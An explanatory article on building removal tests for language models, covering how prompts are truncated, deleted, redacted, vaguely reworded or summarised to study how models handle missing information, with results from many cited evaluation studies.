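# Truncating and redacting prompts to test how AI models handle missing information

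## What a removal test is and why evaluators use one

Evaluators use a removal test to find out how an AI model behaves when a request lacks necessary information. They start with a prompt (the text a user gives the model) that contains everything the task requires, remove some of the information, and compare what the model does with the two versions. Most evaluations of language models use only complete prompts, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, although people often leave things out when they write to a chatbot. With a removal test, evaluators can reuse those complete prompts, along with their answer keys and scoring programs, to study incomplete requests.

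Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI assistant, "Please refund order 4417 to my Visa ending in 0932." The assistant can look up the order and the card and issue the refund. Now suppose she writes "Please refund order 4417 to the card I used last time." If she paid for that order with the Visa and has since bought something else with a Mastercard, "last time" could mean either card. If she instead writes "Please refund my order to my Visa ending in 0932" from an account with three recent orders, the order number is missing, and the assistant can't tell from the message which order she means.

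### Ambiguity and underspecification

The message about "last time" is ambiguous because its wording allows two or more readings. The message without the order number is underspecified, meaning it lacks information needed to determine the right response.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define underspecification precisely in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. A task is fully specified if the right answer is the same in every state of the world consistent with what the model knows, and underspecified if two of those states call for different answers. In their example, a guessing game, a player who knows only that the animal can swim cannot tell a penguin from a dolphin. In the shop example, the customer's message is incomplete because she has three orders and could want a refund for any of them. The same message would be complete if she had placed only one order.

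Underspecification therefore depends on a prompt's context as well as its wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language itself, and underspecification as the result of a query and its context together. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a more practical test for software tasks, which is whether the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. Under this test, a gap still counts as a gap even if a model happens to guess what was missing.

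Other authors define ambiguity and underspecification differently. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, call a request ambiguous when it has several valid readings, each with a potentially complete answer, and underspecified when nobody could carry it out without further information. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, follow a tradition in linguistics that counts ambiguity as one kind of underspecification. They group a question with a missing part ("what's the capital?") with a question about "the Giants" that could concern football or baseball. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) labels "What's the weather like?" ambiguous, though the question is missing a place. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, focus on requirements that the writer of a prompt never states. Percentages of "ambiguous" prompts from these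 works are not comparable until the reader has checked what each work counted.

### The matched pair

A complete prompt and its incomplete version form a matched pair when both are scored against the same intended task. Laban and colleagues use a school arithmetic problem about a boy, Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. The answer is five hours. They split such problems into pieces and give them to the model over several turns. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Nobody could work out the answer from that piece alone, but the evaluator knows the intended answer is still five hours because they have the complete version.

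Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, set the comparison out formally. In slightly simplified notation:

effect = average over q of [ S(a(u(q)); q) − S(a(q); q) ]

Here q is the complete prompt, and the removal operator u is the rule or procedure that turns it into an incomplete one, u(q). One of Wen and colleagues' operators replaces technical terms with everyday ones, such as "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". The model's answer to the complete prompt is a(q), and its answer to the incomplete prompt is a(u(q)). S(answer; q) is a score for how well an answer serves the intent behind q. To calculate the effect, the evaluator subtracts the score for a(q) from the score for a(u(q)) and averages the differences over all the prompts the operator can be applied to. An operator that removes order numbers, for example, can only be applied to prompts that contain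 one. A negative effect means that the model did worse without the information.

Both answers are scored against q, even though the model never saw q when it answered the cut prompt. Suppose the shop's assistant receives "Please refund my order" and refunds the wrong one of three. The refund satisfies the cut prompt, and only the original message shows that the assistant chose the wrong order.

The result depends heavily on what S measures. Wen and colleagues tested deep research agents, AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. For most agents and benchmarks, the reports covered substantially less of the needed content when the researchers removed a question's scope (such as its time period or population) or blurred its technical terms. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for, showed no significant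 change. The agents were writing well-sourced reports on something other than what the user wanted to know, so an evaluator who scored only the citations would have missed the problem.

The subtraction matters too, because a model can do quite well on an incomplete prompt by guessing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on MediQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about patients. They gave it either the whole case or only the opening information, and did not allow it to ask anything. On the three parts of the collection, it scored 0.69, 0.60 and 0.58 with the opening information and 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 with the whole case, so the effects are −0.22, −0.28 and −0.28. The model needed the missing details to answer about a quarter of the questions correctly. It got most of the rest right without them, probably by choosing the most likely option. Without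 the comparison, a score of 0.69 might be mistaken for evidence that the model copes well with limited information.

### Why evaluators make incomplete prompts

Vague requests are common. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran an automatic classifier over four well-known sets of test questions, and it marked between 16% and just over half of the questions as underspecified. Those shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with an expert's labels only 77% of the time, but even 16% is a lot of questions. Since users and benchmark writers already produce so many vague requests, it seems odd to create more by removing information from prompts.

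A real vague request seldom comes with a record of what its author meant. The question in their title, "Who is the richest club in the championship?", comes from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The dataset's answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City, and the scoring counted that as an error. Whether it was one depends on which championship the searcher had in mind, what "richest" meant and which year they were asking about, none of which was recorded. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the same reason for not testing on naturally vague software issues, which have no verified complete version to compare them with.

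A removal test avoids this problem because the evaluator starts with the complete prompt and so knows the intent before removing anything. It also holds the task fixed. If a model does worse on vague questions than on clear ones, the vague ones may have been about harder subjects. Comparing the same question with and without one detail rules out that explanation.

Evaluators can also build the pair by starting with a vague question and completing it. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had a language model rewrite the questions their classifier had marked as vague so that each one pointed to its recorded answer. GPT-4o's score on one set, HotpotQA, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%, and scores went up in seven of the eight comparisons. (The exception was a set of quiz questions, which tend to be complete already.) But the rewriting model was given the answers and could have added hints to the new wording.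 The researchers checked for shared vocabulary and found little, but they still describe the result as an upper bound. The problem is hard to avoid, because the recorded answer is nearly the only evidence of what a real vague question was meant to ask. A removal test starts with the complete question, so evaluators don't have to reconstruct its intent.

Without the complete version of a prompt, an evaluator can't reliably detect missing information by asking the model the same thing several times and checking whether the answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tried this with coding models on underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. On average, the answers varied more than with the complete ones. But on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. In those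 cases the model kept to one reading of the task, and nothing in its output indicated that the description was missing anything.

Earlier datasets dealt with the missing record in other ways. AmbigQA, from 2020, uses 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to each question and rewrote the question to match each one. More than half of the questions were ambiguous. A system does well by finding all the readings, so it doesn't matter which one the searcher meant.

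ClariQ, from the same year, was a public challenge about asking clarifying questions. In *ConvAI3*, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) defined an ambiguous question as one with more than one possible answer, a definition broad enough to include "name a prime number". Their fuller account, *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021), describes how they built the data. They took topics from a long-running competition for search engines, and expert annotators turned them into conversational requests and rated each from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarifying. "What is average charitable donation?" got a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" got a 4. Crowd workers then received a request and one specific interest, such as Neil Young's tour dates, and answered clarifying questions as if that interest were their own. ClariQ therefore has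 an intent to score against, but the researchers attached it to a request that was already vague.

### What a model may reasonably do about a gap

The effect formula can count a good reply as a failure. If the shop's assistant replies "Which of your three orders do you mean?", it scores zero for task success because it has refunded nothing, yet that is probably the best reply available. Evaluators therefore need to decide what counts as a good response to missing information, apart from whether the task got done. There are four candidates, and each is right in different circumstances.

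Asking is right when the missing detail changes the outcome, the user is there to supply it, and a wrong guess would do more harm than the question. Pu and colleagues, who study agents that carry out long office and programming tasks, count the drawbacks of asking as the interruption to the person, the delay to the work, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, tells them to avoid trivial clarifying questions, but to lean towards checking with the user before potentially costly actions if the user may have made a mistake. A refund to the wrong order is a nuisance to reverse, so the assistant should ask.

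When one reading is much more likely than the others and a mistake would be easy to undo, the model can proceed on an assumption, as long as it states the assumption so the user can correct it. Many sensible replies combine an assumption with a question. In an example from the Model Spec, a user wants to book a business trip to London. The model lists what it plans to do, notes that it will assume non-stop flights, and asks for a go-ahead before spending any money.

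A conditional answer gives the result for each possibility, such as "If you bought it in the last 30 days, you can have a refund; otherwise, you can have store credit." It suits cases where there are only a few possibilities and the user wants information rather than an action. If the user wants a refund and the model can't tell which of two orders they mean, it shouldn't refund both in the hope that one is right.

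Abstention means declining to answer because the information does not support an answer. It is appropriate when nobody in the conversation can fill the gap. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that in practice, no available evidence can close some gaps. A model that has half a patient's record, and no one to ask for the other half, does better to say that the record doesn't settle the diagnosis than to present the most likely disease as a settled diagnosis.

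Silently filling the gap is sometimes acceptable, even though it is not on the list. Every request leaves something out, and a model that pointed out every omission would be tedious to use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models acting on a user's behalf should fill in details themselves while keeping side effects under control. Yang and colleagues found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but that prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording. A model can reasonably choose the tone of an email without comment, but it is much less reasonable for it to fill in a missing order number that way.

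The first doubt about any removal test is whether the cut removed something the model needs, because that determines which of these responses deserves credit. If the shop always refunds the card used for the purchase, the assistant doesn't need the card number, so deleting it from the customer's message leaves no gap. A cut can also turn one complete task into another. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34, which becomes a request to find all users once the age range is removed. A model that lists everyone has followed its instructions but is still marked as failing.

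The other doubt is whether the gap is realistic. Deleting an order number from a carefully written prompt may leave a sentence that no hurried customer would type. The edit may also leave traces, and a model that detects them could be reacting to signs of a test rather than to the missing number.

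## Ways of taking information out of a prompt

Different ways of removing the same fact from a prompt can leave very different text. In "Please refund order 4417 to my Visa ending in 0932", "order 4417" could become "my order", "order [REDACTED]" or "that order". Only the second version shows that something was removed, and the third sounds as if the customer has already said which order she means.

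### Truncation

To truncate a prompt, an evaluator picks a point and discards everything before or after it. One line of code can do this to thousands of prompts. But the evaluator chooses only where to cut, so which facts disappear depends on the order the writer put them in. Cutting the end off the customer's message removes her card details. If she had written "Please refund my Visa ending in 0932 for order 4417", the same cut would remove the order number instead.

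A cut at an arbitrary character can also leave false information behind. If a request is cut off partway through the order number, "Please refund order 44" still contains an order number, but the wrong one. The message appears complete, so an assistant that looks up order 44 hasn't overlooked a gap.

Cutting text by character also causes trouble because models read text in tokens, chunks that are often whole words. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that end partway through a token. Given the text "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, assigned a probability of only 0.002 to "g" coming next. The model had learned that "processing" is always a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" were evidence that the word was not "processing".

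In English, a cut after a complete word avoids splitting a token as long as no space follows, because tokens usually include the space before a word and not the one after it. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. When that part ended inside a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better. In a chat, a model writes a reply instead of finishing the user's last word, so there is no reason to expect a loss that large. Still, an evaluator who cuts at arbitrary characters can't be sure whether a worse reply comes from the missing information or from the broken word.

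A cut between words leaves an obviously unfinished sentence, such as "Please refund order 4417 to my Visa ending in". That suits a study of interrupted speech or messages sent too early, but a model can spot the problem from the grammar alone. Cutting at the end of a sentence removes that clue. If a customer wrote "My kettle leaks. Please refund order 4417 to my Visa ending in 0932", dropping the second sentence leaves an ordinary complaint but removes the order number, the card and the refund request together, so the evaluator can't tell which loss changed the model's reply.

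### Silent deletion

With deletion, the evaluator removes a chosen span and closes the gap. This gives much better control than truncation, because the span can be a single fact. Deleting the characters may break the sentence ("Please refund order to my Visa"), in which case someone has to repair the grammar, by hand or with a language model.

In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) started with 575 complete queries that GPT-4o had written and human reviewers had checked. Each query called for one or more of 906 online tools, such as a weather service. A tool needs certain inputs, called arguments, to run, and the researchers removed the words that supplied them by hand. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" Some queries supplied several arguments and could be cut in more than one way, so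 the researchers ended up with 599 incomplete queries.

This way of choosing a span doesn't require anyone to judge whether the location matters, because the weather tool's definition lists a location among its inputs. The shortened question is also good English and shows no sign of editing.

Whether the location is really missing depends on the product. A phone's assistant can often look up the phone's location, so "What is the weather?" is a complete request, and it's how most people would ask. A chatbot on a website may not have the user's location. Treviño and colleagues gave their models a query and a set of tools but no access to a user's phone or history, so their results apply best to assistants that have no information about the user. A model that always asks "Which city?" would do well on their test but would annoy people using it on a phone.

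The models could also answer some queries without the deleted details. On 33% of the incomplete queries, GPT-4o responded that it had enough information and then gave an answer that passed. For example, if a question about how a stock was doing no longer named the company, a model might default to the S&P 500, the best-known index of US shares. GPT-4o also judged these answers. Unless it was given the company name from the original query, it would have had little basis for rejecting an answer about the S&P 500.

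Deleted information can remain elsewhere in the prompt too. In an example office task from Pu and colleagues, an agent has to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". They delete the instruction to calculate the earnings but leave both files and both column headings. They expect a good agent to ask what to calculate, though most people could work that out from what is left.

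### Redaction with a visible mark

Redaction replaces the removed span with a placeholder, such as a blank, the word [REDACTED] or a label like [CITY]. The sentence keeps its structure, and the placeholder shows the model where text is missing.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, measured how much such marks help. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the cut version, and asked which lines were missing. The score, called F1, is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few that are not missing. A mark at each gap raised the scores of all three models they tried it on:

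| Model | No mark | Ten underscores | The words "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each part of a text to the others. Attention works on text that is present, and a silent deletion leaves no text at the gap. The models date from early 2025, and they could see the complete version, which a model in a removal test can't. The experiment supports the idea that marks make gaps easier to find, but it doesn't measure how often a model will notice a silent gap in an ordinary request.

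Marks also have a drawback, because only someone who already knows where the gap is can add one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) raises this problem about models that check AI-written clinical notes for omissions. In a removal test, the evaluator does know where the gap is, but marking it gives the model much of the answer. A model that sees "Please refund order [REDACTED]" and asks for the order number has shown that it can read the mark, but it might still have missed the gap in "Please refund my order".

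An unfilled placeholder marks missing information by accident. Many applications build prompts from templates, such as "Please refund order {order_number}", and if the program fails to insert the value, the model receives the braces and the name inside them. A specific name like {order_number} shows what is missing, but many placeholders have vaguer names. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), a study of templates in real applications, found that 4.44% of placeholders were called "text" and 2.35% "input", names that could stand for anything. Evaluators imitating this fault should copy placeholder names from real software, including the vague ones.

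### Privacy redaction in real prompts

Companies also use visible redaction to protect personal data. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a program that checks each prompt before it leaves the company and replaces personal details with placeholders such as [PERSON_1]. The model works with the placeholders, and the company's software can put the real values back into the model's output.

The right response to such a mark may be the opposite of the right response in a removal test. Suppose the shop's assistant receives "Please refund order [ORDER_1]" and the shop's software still holds the number. The assistant should use the placeholder, because asking the customer to type the number again would defeat the purpose of the redaction. In a removal test, nobody will put the number back, so the assistant should ask for it. A model that is used to privacy placeholders could fail the test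 by treating the mark as one of them, even if it detected that the number was missing.

The kind of mark that replaces removed text also matters. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other identifying details in eleven benchmarks with numbered labels, so that every "London" in a text became location 1 and every "Berlin" location 2. Scores typically fell by less than five percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and instruction following, but GPT-4o mini's score fell by 47 points on a benchmark that requires models to answer from retrieved documents. None of the five models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

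They also tried other kinds of mark with GPT-4o mini. Labels that kept different people and places distinct did significantly better than one mark for everything, such as [REDACTED]. If a text says that Anna owes Ben money and Ben owes Carl, a reader who sees [REDACTED] four times can't work out who owes whom. Numbered labels remove only the names, so they are the better choice when a prompt mentions several people or things of the same kind. Telling the model that the prompt was anonymised made no discernible difference.

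Much of what privacy tools remove doesn't matter to the answer. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) used 315 messages, each with at least three personal details, from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. For each model, the researchers searched for the most heavily disguised version of a message that still produced an answer GPT-4o judged acceptable. With GPT-5, 85.7% of the details could be removed, compared with only 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open model. The researchers put the real details back into each answer before GPT-4o judged it, so a letter addressed to [NAME1] wasn't penalized for the placeholder. Even so, an evaluator who runs a privacy tool over ordinary prompts and calls the results "incomplete" will mostly be testing a strong model on prompts that still contain everything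 it needs.

Removing details that are important to the task can go badly wrong. *PromptPET* (2026), which presents a tool for disguising prompts, reports a "bimodal utility collapse" when the tool does this. Bimodal means that the results fall into two clusters, so the average may describe hardly any of the actual answers.

In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt in 75% to 80% of comparisons. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that most details are dispensable, because the answers came from a small model, with 4 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues found that small models cope least well with missing details. The comparisons also don't measure how much better the preferred answers were.

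Automatic redaction sometimes removes the wrong words. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency, whose developers masked personal details in the documents it draws on. The answers improved because the model stopped copying details from old cases into new replies. But two common Romanian words were mistakenly included in the list of usernames to mask. The program removed them everywhere for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages before anyone noticed. An evaluator who uses an off-the-shelf redaction tool could have the same problem and wrongly attribute its effects to the missing names.

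Some privacy tools insert an invented value instead of a mark. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, compared this with plain removal on 384 prompts, using a reward model (a model trained to score answers) as the judge. When the prompt asked for a practical task and the detail concerned someone's health, removal scored 14.04 points higher on the reward model's scale. Given an invented illness, the model solved the wrong problem. In personal conversations, an invented health detail scored slightly higher than removal, by 1.64 points, apparently because the model could respond to it with sympathy. Invented values are useless for a removal test because the altered prompt looks complete, so a model that follows it has made no mistake.

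### Vague replacement

Vague replacement swaps a precise detail for a general phrase, so the sentence stays whole and nothing marks the gap. Pu and colleagues have a language model rewrite the prompt using one of three instructions: delete the detail and smooth over the sentence, replace the detail with vague language such as "the file", or replace it with a generic reference such as "appropriate format".

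They show all three on the same office task. An agent has to open a spreadsheet of survey data, make a copy of one sheet and format it. The evaluators remove two details, the colour code "#87CEEB" and the words "horizontally centered". The instructions then end like this:

| Version | Background colour of the header cells | Position of the cell values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "to skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
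| Deletion | no colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vague replacement | "to a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic replacement | "to an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

Deletion works well for the colour, because a busy colleague might write "Change the background color of top-header cells" and the missing detail is obvious. It works badly for the alignment, because the agent is left with an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells", which is always true. Nobody would write that, so an agent that notices how strange it is may be reacting to the editing.

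The vague version reads better but removes less information. It still contains the word "centered", which most people would take to mean horizontally centred, so little of the second detail is lost. It also still indicates that the colour should be blue and that one particular shade is right.

The generic version has a different problem because it arguably creates a new task, like the request for users aged 18 to 34 that turns into a request for all users. Someone who asks for "an appropriate color" seems to be leaving the choice to the agent. Pale green would satisfy that request, but the scoring expects sky blue.

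All three versions also differ from the original in ways unrelated to colour or alignment. The rewriting model corrected the English, so "make formatting" became "make formatting edits". These small changes are easy to miss, and they mean the missing detail is no longer the only difference within the matched pair.

Pu and colleagues compared the three strategies on 233 candidate variants of tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, cheaper Google model, as the agent. They call a variant outcome-critical if the agent fails every time without the missing detail and the variant has not turned into a new task. Deletion produced 146 outcome-critical variants, generic replacement 151 and vague replacement 173. The agent succeeded at least once in three tries on 29.6% of the variants made by deletion, 27.5% of those made by generic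 replacement and 19.2% of those made by vague replacement.

Their explanation is that phrases like "the file" or "an appropriate color" often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while an agent may notice when information is deleted completely and ask about it. That sounds plausible, and it would make vague replacement the harder test of whether a model notices a gap.

The numbers only partly support this explanation. "An appropriate color" comes from the generic version, and generic replacement was barely harder than deletion. If any smooth phrase encouraged guessing, both kinds of replacement should have been clearly harder. The comparison also measures how often the agent succeeded, not how often it asked questions, so we can't tell whether deletion made it more likely to ask. The variants came from only 13 tasks and were tested with one agent. (The published counts for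 vague replacement add up to 229 instead of 233, but four variants are too few to change the order of the strategies.) It's reasonable to conclude that the choice of strategy can change the success rate by about ten points, but the reason is still unclear.

A general phrase also reveals more than a placeholder. Zhou and colleagues had two other models try to guess the original details from the disguised messages. In the ShareGPT conversations, the models recovered 14.9% of the details replaced by a general phrase and 5.1% of those replaced by a placeholder. In WildChat, the figures were 11.9% and 7.7%. Each pair of figures compares different details, because the search used a general phrase mainly where a placeholder had spoiled the answer. Still, the higher rate for general phrases makes sense, since "a city in the U.S." narrows the possibilities far more than [GEOLOCATION] does.

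### Summarising

An evaluator can also ask a language model to summarize the whole prompt. Pu and colleagues mention an earlier project that used such summaries to turn fixed coding exercises into interactive ones. The model being tested started from the summary and received feedback over several turns.

Summarising suits long prompts, such as a page-long software specification, where deleting one detail would barely change anything. It produces fluent text and takes only one request to a model. However, the evaluator does not control what the model leaves out. Two summaries of the same prompt may omit different things, so the evaluator has to compare each one with the original to find what is missing. A summary also tends to keep the main point and drop the specifics, so it usually removes many details at once.

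Summarising a prompt leaves traces in its style. A customer might write three rambling sentences about a leaking kettle, and the summary might be "Customer requests a refund for a defective kettle." The summary is grammatical, but customers don't refer to themselves as "customer". Asking the summarising model to keep the first person helps, though the text will probably still be neater than the original.

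Some privacy tools change a user's style deliberately. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one that rewrites a prompt before a remote model receives it. The tool must remove names, exact locations and account numbers, swap in neutral words and tidy the punctuation, so that nobody can recognise the writer. Models therefore also receive prompts that another model has smoothed out in real use, not only in tests.

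### Withholding atomic details

The most elaborate operator splits the prompt into parts before removing anything. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use it to train an assistant that asks questions before generating an image. They start with a very detailed description of a picture. A language model splits it into atomic details, each a single fact, then gives each detail a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it should affect the result and writes a yes-or-no check for it, such as "Is the car red?"

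A random draw then determines which details to withhold. The number withheld varies by description, and details with a higher weight are more likely to be withheld. A second model writes a short, natural request using only the remaining details. Because it writes the request from scratch, the text has no gaps or leftover sentence fragments like "are in their cells".

The evaluator gets an exact list of what is missing and a ready-made check for each item. A withheld detail stays hidden unless the assistant asks about it or guesses it, whereas the model eventually receives every piece of Laban and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

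One weakness is that details overlap. Liu and colleagues measured this in their privacy study by removing personal statements singly and in pairs:

interaction = effect of removing A and B together − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

If A and B are unrelated, the result should be near zero. A positive number suggests they carry some of the same information. For example, a person who says she is a student has more or less told the model that she studies, so removing only the statement about studying changes little. A negative number means losing both is worse than the two separate losses would suggest. Statements about health and about interests or beliefs averaged −6.05, perhaps because one often explains the other, as when an illness leads someone to change how they live. Withholding one detail of a related pair may therefore remove almost nothing, while withholding both may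 remove more than the list suggests.

The rewriting also introduces a difference in style, because the complete prompt is in its author's words and the incomplete one is in a model's. A fairer comparison would have the same model write both prompts, one from all the details and the other from the reduced list.

### Comparing the operators

The ratings in this table assume an evaluator who takes reasonable care. A rushed deletion can read worse than a good redaction.

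| Operator | Control over what is lost | Fluency | Visible trace | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation inside a word or sentence | Low: depends on word order | Poor | Obvious: the text stops short | Almost nothing |
| Truncation between sentences | Low: often removes several facts at once | Good | Usually none | Almost nothing |
| Silent deletion | High, unless the fact survives elsewhere in the prompt | Good after repair, sometimes odd | None, or a strange sentence | Hand editing, or one model request and a check |
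| Redaction with a mark | High, though one mark for everything also hides who is who | Broken at the mark | Obvious: shows where the gap is and sometimes what is missing | Low if a program can find the details reliably |
| Vague replacement | Medium: the phrase may keep part of the detail or hand the choice to the model | Good | Slight: a general phrase where a precise one would be normal | One model request and a check that the detail has really gone |
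| Summarising | Low: the summarising model chooses | Very good | Slight: neat, impersonal style | One model request, then a comparison with the original |
| Withholding atomic details | High, apart from overlapping details | Very good | Slight: the whole request is in a model's words | Highest: splitting, weighting, writing checks and rewriting |

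## Choosing what to remove and checking that it was needed

A task may not need the detail an evaluator deletes, even if the deletion is clean. Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund the cracked mug from order 4417 to my Visa ending in 0932." The card number is unnecessary if the shop always refunds the original card. Deleting "the cracked mug from" leaves a complete request, but for a refund of the whole order. Deleting the order number leaves a gap if the customer has bought the same mug three times.

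Only the message without the order number tests whether the assistant notices that it lacks information it needs. The message without the card number is still useful as a control, because it shows whether the assistant asks for information it doesn't need.

To check whether a deleted detail was needed, evaluators can try to prove that it was, ask an expert, or run the task without it and look at the result.

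### Proving that a fact is needed

Proof works best in mathematics and logic, where the prompt states all the relevant facts. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. P is the set of premises, Q is the question, and F(P, Q) is the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set, P′. The result is a missing premise problem if

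|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars mean "the number of answers in". The full premises establish exactly one answer, and the reduced premises don't.

In one of their problems, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each sprint is 60 metres, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. Without the sprint length, we can work out only that he runs nine sprints a week, not the total distance, so F(P′, Q) is empty and the deletion meets the definition. If the premises also included his distance per session, 180 metres, the same deletion would not meet the definition, because 3 × 180 still gives 540.

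Fan and colleagues built most of their matched pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They picked problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and had people discard any problem that was still solvable, which left 582. They found no workable rule for MATH 500, a set of competition problems, so they chose 58 by hand.

One of the competition problems shows why this is harder. A school has 360 pupils. 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry, and 15 take none of them. 180 take calculus, and twice as many take chemistry as physics. 75 take calculus and chemistry, 75 take physics and chemistry, and 30 take physics and calculus. If p is the number taking physics, counting the 345 pupils who take at least one subject gives

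345 = 180 + 2p + p − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15

so p is 110. If an evaluator deletes "180 take calculus", any whole number from 90 to 140 fits the remaining facts. A reader has to set up the equation to see that, and a hurried annotator could easily keep a deletion that left the answer intact.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and made 300 problems by attaching the wrong question to a story. In one, a story about Paco's cookies is followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. These problems are clearly unanswerable, but they have no complete version, so researchers can't use them to see how a model's behaviour changes when information is removed.

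Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use a definition that also identifies what is missing. They treat a task as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, rules that connect them, the values already known, and a target to work out. The task is underspecified if the rules and the known values don't determine the target. In their smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now:

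y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The target y depends on x₀, the number of eggs Janet started with. Learning x₀ would be enough to find y, so {x₀} is a sufficient set. Li and colleagues call a problem 1-sufficient if learning one variable is enough to solve it, and they use only such problems for their incomplete tasks. The model chooses a question from a list that includes "No questions needed". Asking how many eggs Janet ate is wrong because that number is already in the problem.

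Li and colleagues had annotators solve each original school maths problem, and dropped any problem that the annotators read differently from its author. Three annotators then translated each remaining problem into equations, and a program checked that the equations gave the right answer. After these checks, the researchers withheld a value and any facts that were irrelevant to the answer, so a model has to work out which of the missing facts it needs.

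The proof applies to the equations, which can leave out something an ordinary reader would assume. If Janet had "a carton of eggs", the equations would contain an unknown number, but many readers would assume twelve. Annotators sometimes wrote different equations for the same problem, and Li and colleagues kept every version that gave the right answer.

Whether a missing fact is needed also depends on what counts as an answer. In QuestBench's planning tasks, the model sees part of the starting arrangement of some blocks and has to find the shortest plan for reaching a goal. Sometimes a block's position is unknown but the shortest plan is the same wherever the block is, so the model should ask nothing. Li and colleagues require the shortest plan because the goal can be reached from every starting arrangement. If they accepted any plan that reached the goal, they say, the model would have nothing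 to find out.

Huang and colleagues extended QuestBench to problems with several missing facts in their test suite MT-InfoSeek. They look for the smallest set of variables that would settle the answer whatever their values. Suppose a player knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers would settle every case. If the animal is a shark, learning that it has gills is enough, but a turtle requires all three facts. (Huang and colleagues say that a penguin does too, but feathers alone would identify it.) After the same deletion, a model may therefore need more facts to reach one hidden answer than another.

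### Asking experts

Nobody can write out all the law that bears on a client's question as equations, so *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, relies on practising attorneys. It contains 58 base queries and 144 deficient variants that lack facts material to the legal outcome. The attorneys annotated the queries, which cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions.

The benchmark sorts missing facts into eight categories and three "structural failure modes", called switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Judging by their names, a switch changes which answer is right, a gating fact decides whether a rule applies, and a fatal prerequisite can defeat a claim by itself. In an invented example, a tenant asks whether she can recover her deposit. The state she lives in could be a switch, because it may change the landlord's deadline for returning the deposit. Whether she rented a home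 or a shop could be a gating fact, because it may decide whether the residential rules apply. The date would be a fatal prerequisite, because if the time limit for suing has passed, she may have no claim however strong her case is otherwise.

A tenant might leave out any of these facts because she doesn't know they matter, and an evaluator without legal training might not notice they were missing. An attorney can spot the omissions without a formal proof.

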